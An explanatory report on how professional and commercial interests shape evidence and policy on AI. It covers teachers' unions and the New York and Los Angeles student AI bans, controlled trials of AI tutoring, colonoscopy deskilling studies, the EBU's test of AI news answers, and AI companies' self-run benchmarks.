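Teachers' unions bargain over jobs, workload and control of the classroom, and class size affects jobs most directly. A school with 500 pupils needs 20 teachers if the contract caps classes at 25. If the district wins a higher cap by arguing that AI tutors make classes of 30 manageable, the school needs only 17. The union then has a reason to doubt the tutors whether or not they work.

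Pupils have a stake in class size too. In Tennessee's STAR experiment in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned young children to classes of 13–17 or 22–25. Those in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average pupil past roughly 8% of the others. A union that defends small classes may therefore be protecting children as well as jobs, although good individual help from an AI tutor could make small classes matter less.

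Teachers have weaker legal protection from competition than doctors or lawyers. Public schools generally have to hire certified teachers, but many states let private schools hire uncertified ones, and nobody needs a licence to tutor a child. Teachers can't accuse a chatbot of unauthorised practice, so they mostly try to influence what schools buy and allow.

AI can also make teachers' work easier. Roy and colleagues (2024) gave some science teachers in England access to ChatGPT and a guide to using it, and found that this cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, or 31%, with no detected loss of quality. In a national survey, Education Week (2026) found that about six in ten American teachers now use AI in their work. Teachers stand to gain from AI that plans lessons but lose from AI that teaches students, and their unions' positions match these interests fairly closely.

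### What the unions ask for

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has 1.8 million members, including some nurses and other public employees. In *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, its president, Weingarten (2026), called for schools to ban screens up to second grade, when children are about seven, and to keep elementary pupils from using AI themselves. She also wanted to ban companion chatbots, which act as friends or confidants, for anyone under 16.

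In September 2026 the AFT announced a privacy and safety standard with Microsoft. The company may not sell pupils' data or use it to train AI, its AI may not make decisions without human oversight, and the company must explain in plain language how its tools work. School districts can put these terms in their contracts, and the union says a district could then end a contract and seek damages if Microsoft broke them. The terms applied to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November, according to Education Week (2026).

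Most of these terms do not protect jobs. A child's data needs protecting however good the AI tutor is, and a company can comply without selling less software. The exception is the rule requiring human review, which also keeps staff in charge of decisions about pupils.

The National Education Association, the larger of the two unions, adopted a policy statement on AI in July 2024. The statement called the interaction between students and educators irreplaceable and opposed tools that would displace it. But it said that schools should adopt AI once there is evidence that a tool suits its intended users, and that they could run trials without such evidence if they stop when the results are poor. A good product could meet that standard of evidence, but no product could overcome the objection to displacing educators, because the statement treats the value of the human teacher as settled in advance,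 much as the AMA does with doctors' judgment.

### The training academy that AI companies fund

In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to TechIntelPro's *AFT Partners with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, and UFT for National AI Academy* (2025). OpenAI said that $2 million of its share would be technical help and computing rather than cash. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about one in ten US teachers.

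That comes to roughly $58 a teacher, or $2.60 a year for each AFT member. The sum is modest for a union of that size, but the companies may gain a lot from it. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) describes the deal as a chance for them to make inroads into schools and win over students. Weingarten told Fortune that the union approached the companies because nobody else was offering to help.

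The union now has two opposing conflicts of interest. Its members could lose jobs to AI, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the harm. AI companies also pay for one of its main projects, which gives it a reason to play the harm down. These incentives could cancel out, but they could just as easily lead the union to a position that suits both its members and its funders, in which teachers use AI freely and pupils use very little.

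The record so far doesn't suggest that the companies' money has stopped the union from criticizing them. Teachers run the training with limited help from the developers, and Weingarten said in May that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. She also complained that they were slow to accept the union's safety standards because doing so would require changes to their products, according to Education Week (2026). That same month she asked for the ban on AI for elementary pupils, which would deprive her funders of young customers. Microsoft then signed the September standard, and Anthropic signed a binding agreement in November covering thousands of schools, according to AFT (2026).

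Critics on the left see this as collusion. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that the union had signed its standard with the company that funds its academy. The site is generally hostile to union leaders, but its account of the arrangement is correct, which is a good reason not to take the union's word that the deal is "iron-clad". A privacy lawyer with no tie to either side could compare the new terms with districts' existing contracts.

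### Who wanted the bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York and Los Angeles, each announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI for the school year. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) describes New York's terms. Blume's *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026) and Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* describe those of Los Angeles.

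| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | Nearly 600,000 | About 378,000 |
| Grades | Preschool to 8th | All |
| High school pupils | Up to 50,000 in supervised pilots | No AI on district devices |
| Who decided | Mayor and schools chancellor | Senior administrators |
| Teachers' own use | Allowed for planning | Allowed |

In New York, the pressure came mainly from parents. The city's looser guidance, issued in March, had told teachers to use caution in deciding how pupils could use AI. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported that many parents protested. According to ArcaMax, more than 4,000 people signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, and 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for a pause. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the March draft had "missed the mark".

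Some teachers from MORE-UFT, a rank-and-file caucus in the city's teachers' union, campaigned alongside the parents. The caucus objects to AI over surveillance, pollution, harm to Black and Brown communities and the loss of critical thinking, and lastly complains that AI "undermines our profession". The petition's signers also included Class Size Matters, which campaigns for smaller classes. So professional interests were present, and at least the caucus stated its own openly. But according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, the coalition also wanted tighter limits on how school staff use AI. Those limits would take a convenience away from teachers.

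The union's leadership played a smaller part. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, gave a mild comment for the city's announcement of the March guidance (New York City Department of Education, 2026). By September he was calling AI "a very dangerous thing", and he said that parents' fears had driven the demand for limits (Taitt, in *No AI until high school*). When a reporter asked Mayor Zohran Mamdani why the union had not come to his announcement, he pointed to a supportive statement from Weingarten. According to Fox Business' *Mamdani bans generative AI for students until 9th grade*, his office had also just sued to block a pay increase for teachers. The lawsuit may have contributed to the union's absence.

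The AFT later took too much credit when it described New York as "adopting our framework". The coalition had launched in autumn 2025, months before Weingarten's speech, and the city's ban extends to eighth grade, well beyond the elementary years she had mentioned.

In Los Angeles, a coalition of parents, teachers and students had pushed for limits on classroom screens for more than a year, according to Education Week (2026). The school board voted for such limits in June. It set no limits on pupils' use of AI but created a committee to recommend a policy, according to Dale. Administrators then blocked AI on their own authority, and board members learned of it at the committee's first meeting. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to say thank you. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the block would stay while the district reviewed teaching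 uses and safeguards. Neither Blume nor Dale mentions a role for the teachers' union.

Job protection therefore doesn't explain either ban well, since most of the people who demanded the bans had no teaching job to protect. The parents could still be wrong. People who sign petitions may not represent other parents, and Mulgrew himself said that parents were reacting to "horror stories".

In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani gave two main reasons for the ban. He argued that children learn by working through hard problems, and said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that would profit. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology non-profit Digital Promise, called the ban a "knee-jerk reaction" in *New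 York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). He argued that richer children would learn to use AI at home and poorer ones would fall behind.

### What controlled studies found about learning

Very little research can settle this argument. In a November 2026 review at Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 papers that gave strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 on AI in education. Most of the rest described how people use AI, or compared groups too loosely to show what caused the difference. Many of the 52 were about university students, and hardly any were about children under ten.

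*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 results from 67 papers that pool earlier studies and report large average gains from AI. It found severe publication bias, meaning that studies with impressive results were much more likely to be published. The individual trials are therefore more useful than the averages that enthusiasts can cite.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial that found harm, with about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' input, instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but scored 17% lower in the exam than those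 without AI. The version that gave hints largely removed the harm.

GPT-4 also got many of the practice problems wrong, which current models would rarely do at that level. But pupils may be tempted to copy even more from a chatbot that is always right.

Something similar seems to have happened outside experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, a maths practice website used from fifth grade to university. After ChatGPT appeared, older students began spending less time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the word problems correctly then fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems. A student who used to get 70% right would get about 64%. Other changes could have affected the two kinds of problem differently, but the pattern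 fits teachers' warnings well.

Pupils have made gains where teachers controlled how AI was used. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) ran a trial with 1,423 pupils in seventh and eighth grade. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Pupils worked with it in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, slightly more than the effect of small classes in Tennessee. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google was testing its own product, so an independent team should repeat the trial.

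A much larger American trial found no overall benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 pupils in sixth to eighth grade who practised maths on a computer, some of them with an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, so those who had it finished fewer questions, and they did no better than the others on a later test. It helped with one kind of question they had practised, but only when the program made them get three in a row right before moving on.

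Mamdani's statement about the research was therefore defensible but a little too strong. The largest independent trial in those grades found no general gain, and Google helped run the trial in Sierra Leone. But Walker and colleagues also list two non-randomised American studies in which sixth-graders who used an AI reading and writing tool scored higher on state tests. Schools have good reason not to buy a tool without proven benefit, but the lack of proof isn't evidence that the tool does harm.

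The bans are also rather poorly matched to the evidence of harm, most of which comes from teenagers and adults using AI to get answers, often on their own. New York banned it in classrooms for younger children, and neither district can stop pupils from using a chatbot at home on their own devices. A classroom ban mainly prevents supervised use, which helped in Sierra Leone. It may still be sensible for six-year-olds, since researchers know almost nothing about how AI affects them, and it gives the districts time to test products.

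New York may struggle to learn much from its year of testing. Officials had little hard data on how much AI schools were using beforehand, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), so a comparison with last year would be guesswork. The city could still assign willing classes to the high school pilots by lottery and compare those chosen with those left out.

Both districts let teachers keep using AI, which is the use the AFT academy has promoted so far. Teachers' use may also harm pupils. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some of 193 teachers in Türkiye a GPT-4o assistant for a semester and followed their 2,816 pupils. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about it. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Most teachers used the assistant to produce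 materials and barely revised them. This is one study of one tool, but a union guided only by the evidence would warn about teachers' use of AI almost as strongly as it warns about pupils' use of chatbots.

### When AI does the teaching

None of these studies shows what happens to children who have AI instead of a teacher. In the Turkish maths trial, every group had the same kind of lesson from a teacher before practising, so the fall in exam scores doesn't measure the effect of having a teacher. It shows that pupils learn less when they skip the work. A school that replaced teachers with AI might let pupils skip the work, or it might use software that withholds answers and checks each step.

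The closest evidence is about single tasks. Ferman and colleagues (2021) tested automated feedback on essays with about 19,000 pupils in 178 Brazilian schools. The feedback raised pupils' scores, and adding human graders did not raise them further, though pupils thought the human feedback was better. In a German trial with 391 pupils, Meyer and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-4's and teachers' comments on essays. Schools could probably let AI do some marking without harming pupils' writing. But marking is a small part of the job. Teachers also notice when a child is hungry, stop fights, and persuade bored pupils to start their essays.

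A 2024 California law, AB 2370, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching staff. The Faculty Association of California Community Colleges sponsored the bill. The original version would have barred colleges from replacing teaching staff with AI but allowed staff to use it as an aid.

The final version of the law protects an instructor's job more than it protects students. A college has to name a qualified instructor, but the law doesn't say how much that person must teach, so one person could in principle be the named instructor for a huge course that AI mostly runs. An existing federal rule addresses this more directly. For students to get federal aid, colleges must provide regular and substantive contact with instructors in online courses. That rule also protects jobs, but only by requiring contact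 that students can use.

The main dispute over schools built around AI concerns Alpha School, a private company that started in Texas. Its pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software, while adults called guides motivate them and run workshops for the rest of the day. Alpha says its pupils score near the top of national tests. But many of its campuses charge $40,000 a year or more, and children whose parents can pay that would probably score well at most schools. Without a comparison group of similar children, the scores can't show whether the software teaches better than a person.

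Unbound Academy, an online school, applied to several states to use the same model with public money. Its founders had a commercial interest, since the school would use software from a company they had started. Arizona's charter school board approved the school by one vote in December 2024. Pennsylvania rejected it a month later because the model was untested. That objection was fair, but a state can't find out whether new models work if it rejects every untested school.

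Officials had some reason for caution. In 2015 Stanford's CREDO research centre found that pupils at online charter schools fell behind similar pupils at ordinary public schools in maths by the equivalent of 180 days of teaching, a whole school year. Those schools predated modern AI, and more of their pupils may already have been struggling in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But many of the schools gave pupils little live contact with a teacher, which is the change teachers now warn about.

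A state could settle more of this by approving one or two such schools on the condition that they admit pupils by lottery when too many apply. Researchers could then compare children who won a place with those who didn't, since all their families had wanted the school. If the winners did as well as the others in maths, reading and attendance after a few years, teachers would have to argue for their jobs on other grounds, such as what children gain from knowing an adult who isn't their parent.

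## How do interests shape the research on AI harm?

Much of the research on AI harm comes from people with a stake in the result. Doctors study whether AI makes doctors worse at their jobs, broadcasters test chatbots that compete with them for audiences, and AI companies test their own products. These interests can affect what the public hears even when nobody lies, because every study involves choices that honest researchers could make differently, and people tend to find good reasons for the choice that suits them.

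### Where an interest can enter a study

If an app checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, dermatologists might ask how many melanomas it misses, while its maker might ask how many people saw a doctor sooner because of it. Both questions are sensible, and the same app could do badly on one and well on the other.

Changing only what researchers compare an AI with can reverse their conclusion about it. Suppose a skin cancer app misses 80 of every 1,000 melanomas, a top specialist misses 30, and the average family doctor misses 120. A dermatology society could truthfully report that the app misses nearly three times as many melanomas as a top specialist, while the company could truthfully report that it misses a third fewer than the average family doctor. Among people who would never have shown the mole to anyone, the app would find 920 of every 1,000 melanomas, which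 would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. A fair comparison would also count false alarms, because an app could avoid missing any melanomas by flagging every mole.

Real doctors vary by at least this much. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* gives results for four experienced doctors at one centre who examined patients' bowels with a camera. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 19.0%, 21.4%, 40.7% and 45.7% of their patients. Some of the gap may come from differences between the patients, but a company and its critics could still choose very different doctors from the same centre as the "experienced doctor" to compare with AI.

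Colonoscopy studies also show that results depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't. But they found advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, equally often with and without AI. The randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* had a similar result, with very small adenomas making up most of the gain. A company will naturally advertise the total, while a sceptic will ask about advanced adenomas. A study can also miss a harm if the outcome it measures is too rare, as deaths were in the study that the nurse anaesthetists' association paid for.

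Someone then has to grade the answers. A news summary or a piece of legal advice has no answer key, so the grader decides whether an omission is trivial or serious. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are plainly bad and another 20 are borderline. A grader who fails a quarter of the borderline answers reports a failure rate of 15%, and one who fails three quarters of them reports 25%. Mixing human and AI answers and hiding which is which, known as blinding, makes the grader more likely to judge both equally strictly. Blinding works imperfectly because graders can often recognize a chatbot's style.

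Interests also influence which results are published. Suppose 40 hospitals each test an AI tool that makes no difference. By the usual statistical standard, about two of them will find a "significant" effect by chance, perhaps one benefit and one harm. If the maker publicises the benefit, a professional journal prints the harm, and the other 38 hospitals publish nothing, readers will see a dispute over whether the tool helps or harms, even though it has no effect.

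The last step is the press release. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from British universities with the papers they described. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper did. When the release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration that journalists often get blamed for was already in the releases.

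### How large these effects have been in medicine

The best measurements of how interests shape research come from studies of drugs and medical devices. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, compared studies paid for by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would.

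The company studies did about as well as the others on standard checks such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and somewhat better on blinding. The bias therefore seems to come from practices those checks miss, such as comparing a product with a weak alternative or leaving a trial unpublished. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a product it expects to fail.

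Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another, and found that 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine tended to beat risperidone when olanzapine's maker paid for the trial, and to lose when risperidone's maker did. The two drugs can't each be better than the other, so their quality can't explain both results. Heres and colleagues pointed to details of trial design, such as the doses chosen for the rival drug.

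Psychotherapy researchers show a similar pattern with much less money at stake. Many of them trained in one method, or even invented it, and have what their field calls an allegiance to it. Luborsky and colleagues (1999) examined 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the therapy that came out ahead, where 1 would be a perfect match. Munder and colleagues (2013) pooled 30 earlier analyses and found a moderate correlation of about 0.26. The results may also partly cause the allegiance, because therapists can grow attached to a method after seeing it work.

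Allegiance matters for AI because it affects even people who have no income at stake. A psychologist who has spent twenty years learning to treat anxiety by talking to people will probably believe in talk therapy, just as an engineer who has spent three years building a chatbot will probably believe in the chatbot. The Dartmouth team that tested Therabot, for example, had also built it.

### Do threatened workers judge AI more harshly?

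If self-interest governs opinions about AI, the workers AI threatens most should have the most negative views of it. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, using 3.8 million Twitter posts from the two months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used a language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative and to infer users' occupations from their profiles. They then looked up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires.

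People whose jobs need more writing skill were less likely to post something positive, while those whose jobs need more mathematics were more likely to be positive and less likely to be negative. The differences were modest, as a one-unit rise in the writing measure lowered the odds of a positive rather than a neutral post by about 10%, and the same rise in the mathematics measure raised them by about 9%.

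This fits the self-interest prediction only in part. ChatGPT could write both code and prose, yet programmers joined the conversation early and with curiosity. Rauchfleisch and colleagues concluded that the main dividing line was between technical work and work with text, rather than exposure to AI. They also cite an earlier study by Miyazaki and colleagues, who expected people in occupations at risk of replacement to be more negative but didn't find that they were. Writers also had other grounds for complaint. Many of their angriest posts followed a viral account of someone publishing a children's book made with AI, and raised ethical objections as well as fears about the value of creative work. All the posts date from a winter when few programmers had reason to worry about their jobs.

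In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Yet radiologists were far from uniformly hostile to AI. Huisman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,041 radiologists and trainees, mostly in Europe, and found that 38% feared replacement while 48% were open to AI and keen to work with it. Those who knew more about AI feared it less, perhaps because learning about it calmed them or because calmer radiologists were more willing to learn.

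Experiments come closer than surveys of general opinions about AI to testing whether a stake changes how someone rates a particular answer. Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed 265 doctors, about half radiologists, chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as AI-generated. Emergency and general hospital doctors, who read X-rays less often and have less to lose from software that reads them, showed no such difference.

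Self-interest would explain that, but so would expertise, since people who are good at a task may trust their own judgment over a machine's. Reis and colleagues (2024) gave about 2,300 members of the public identical medical advice under different labels, and participants rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. They had no jobs in medicine to protect, so self-interest seems less necessary as an explanation. The radiologists' scepticism also gave them little protection from bad advice, because doctors of both kinds made more mistakes after reading wrong advice, whoever they thought had written it.

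Professionals often prefer AI answers when they aren't told the source. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on an internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who weren't told the source preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of their evaluations. The comparison favored the AI, since the doctors were volunteers writing quick replies about a quarter as long as ChatGPT's. But the difference in length also made ChatGPT's answers fairly easy to identify, so graders who wanted to protect their profession could have marked them down.

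Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked people from leading creative writing programmes to choose between passages by trained human writers and AI imitations of well-known authors, without knowing the source. They strongly preferred the human passages when the AI had received only instructions and examples. Once the researchers had trained the model on an author's complete works, the same kind of expert tended to prefer the AI passages. Although AI threatens their work, these writers apparently judged the passages on quality, so their earlier low marks for AI look more like a fair assessment than a grudge.

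### The colonoscopy study

The study doctors cite most often on losing skills came from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it.

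Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The suggested explanation is that they had grown used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off.

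The finding serves some of the doctors' interests and goes against others. A profession can use evidence that AI erodes skill to argue for caution, and Public Citizen used it that way against Utah's pilot. But a finding that experienced doctors got worse also reflects poorly on the profession. Public funders paid for the work, and four authors had received fees or equipment from Olympus, which made the AI system, so the finding went against their commercial interests. Romańczyk called the result a surprise, according to Rogelberg (2025).

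The study's design has weaknesses. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they had used AI. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit was more likely.

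In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) worried that the two groups of patients differed in ways the statistics couldn't fully correct. For example, the centres hadn't recorded why 37% of the patients needed an examination, and the researchers didn't know how long doctors had spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The paper also reports a result that got too little attention. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. Careless reliance on the software could explain the drop, but so could a difference between the two groups of patients, if the second had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, the growths that matter most, didn't change. The measure that makes AI look harmful here makes it look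 helpful in company trials, where the number of advanced adenomas found also hardly changed.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. One of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the percentage of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

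| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23% after AI, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so a quarrel between rival camps is unlikely to explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and that the effect may fade.

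The second study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. Still, the Polish result now looks more like a warning worth testing than an established effect.

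News coverage was more confident than the paper. The paper concluded that AI "might reduce" detection, but two of its authors told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Digital Health's article, *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, had a cautious headline but opened by stating as fact that routine use of AI had reduced professionals' abilities.

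### The broadcasters' test of AI news

Journalists compete with AI more directly than most doctors do. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of the news may never visit the site that paid a reporter to gather it. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator. Journalists also write most of what the public reads about AI harm in medicine, law and schools. News organisations like alarming stories about almost anything, so it's hard to say how much their rivalry with AI adds to the alarm in their coverage of it.

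The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, including how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, to the free versions of four AI assistants. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added slant. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

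The test does not appear to have been rigged against the assistants, and several of the broadcasters' choices helped them. The broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies from accessing their articles. They chose popular questions rather than trick questions, and because they had to settle the list early, it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which AI handles badly. Graders didn't know which assistant had written each answer, and project teams rechecked every significant problem the graders reported.

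The graders in the EBU's test knew that every answer came from AI, because none written by people were mixed in. We therefore can't tell how a broadcaster's own bulletins would have done under the same rules. When Scott Maier (2005) asked people quoted in American newspapers to check the stories they appeared in, they found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Those people had their own reasons to complain, and many of the errors were small. The closest figure from the EBU's test is the 81% of answers with a problem of any size, but the methods differ too much to compare the two.

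The 45% also combines very different faults. The table shows how often each assistant had a significant problem, based on the EBU's published counts. The factual accuracy figures exclude misquotations, which the graders scored separately.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sources | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
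| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was the best at getting facts right but by far the worst overall. It often gave no direct source, or gave one that didn't support the claim. This is a serious fault because readers can't check an answer without a source. But publishers also lose a visit when a link is missing, so a panel of readers with no stake in the traffic might have given sources less weight.

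The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gave the figure in its headline as "45% of the time". That 45% includes answers with correct facts but no link, which most people wouldn't call misrepresentation. Tsimitakis (2025) went further in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, presenting the 45% as accuracy errors, for which the EBU's own figure is 20%. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, which an AI assistant helped to draft, made a similar mistake in its headline.

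The full report also gives figures for an improvement that the release mentions only vaguely. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% about half a year later. Yet the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the tests, when it asked a United Nations meeting to recognise public broadcasters as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The 2025 report had asked for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content and for regulators to consider making public broadcasters easier to find. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW, one of the participants, published the findings alongside a call for creators to get "a fair share in the returns".

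The errors were still real. One in five answers had a significant accuracy problem or misquotation, even though the questions were easy and the chatbots had full access to the articles. This would have been useful information for a reader deciding whether to trust a free chatbot in 2025.

One of the EBU's participants, the American broadcaster NPR, has since published a test that came out in AI's favour. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NPR's own account, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries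 above search results did worse.

This doesn't overturn the 2025 result, since recognising known propaganda is only one part of answering news questions. But it included a comparison with what many people would use instead, which the EBU's test lacked. NPR also published the result despite having an obvious reason to prefer a different one.

### AI companies' own evidence

AI companies have more money at stake than any of these groups, and usually more control over the tests. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got up to 85.5% of them right, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and they weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. Microsoft disclosed these limits, then announced the work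 as "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". A professional body that compares a chatbot with the best specialist in the country is also making an unfair comparison, but one that favours the professionals.

AI companies sometimes fund the tests used to evaluate their models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's funding only after the company announced, in December 2024, that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model on the answers. Later models have scored far higher than both results, so the case now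 matters mainly because of how the funding was disclosed.

A company can also run many tests and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous AI answers. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true level by luck alone. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, so their claims needed checking too. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis but confirmed that companies could test privately before a launch.

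The choice of outcome matters as much here as in colonoscopy. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. In some of these visits, an AI system warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the AI, but those clinicians' patients weren't significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI published both results but emphasized the reduction in errors. Reducing errors would still benefit patients if it prevented rare disasters, which a survey of how patients feel would probably miss.

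Companies publish some results that hurt them, and outsiders often can't run these studies without a company's data. Tests that outsiders never hear about are a harder problem. In the United States, sponsors of many drug and device trials must register them publicly and later post the results, so outsiders can tell when results are missing. AI companies, broadcasters and medical societies generally don't have to announce a test of a chatbot before running it. If they did, readers could see which comparator and main measure each had chosen before it knew the results.

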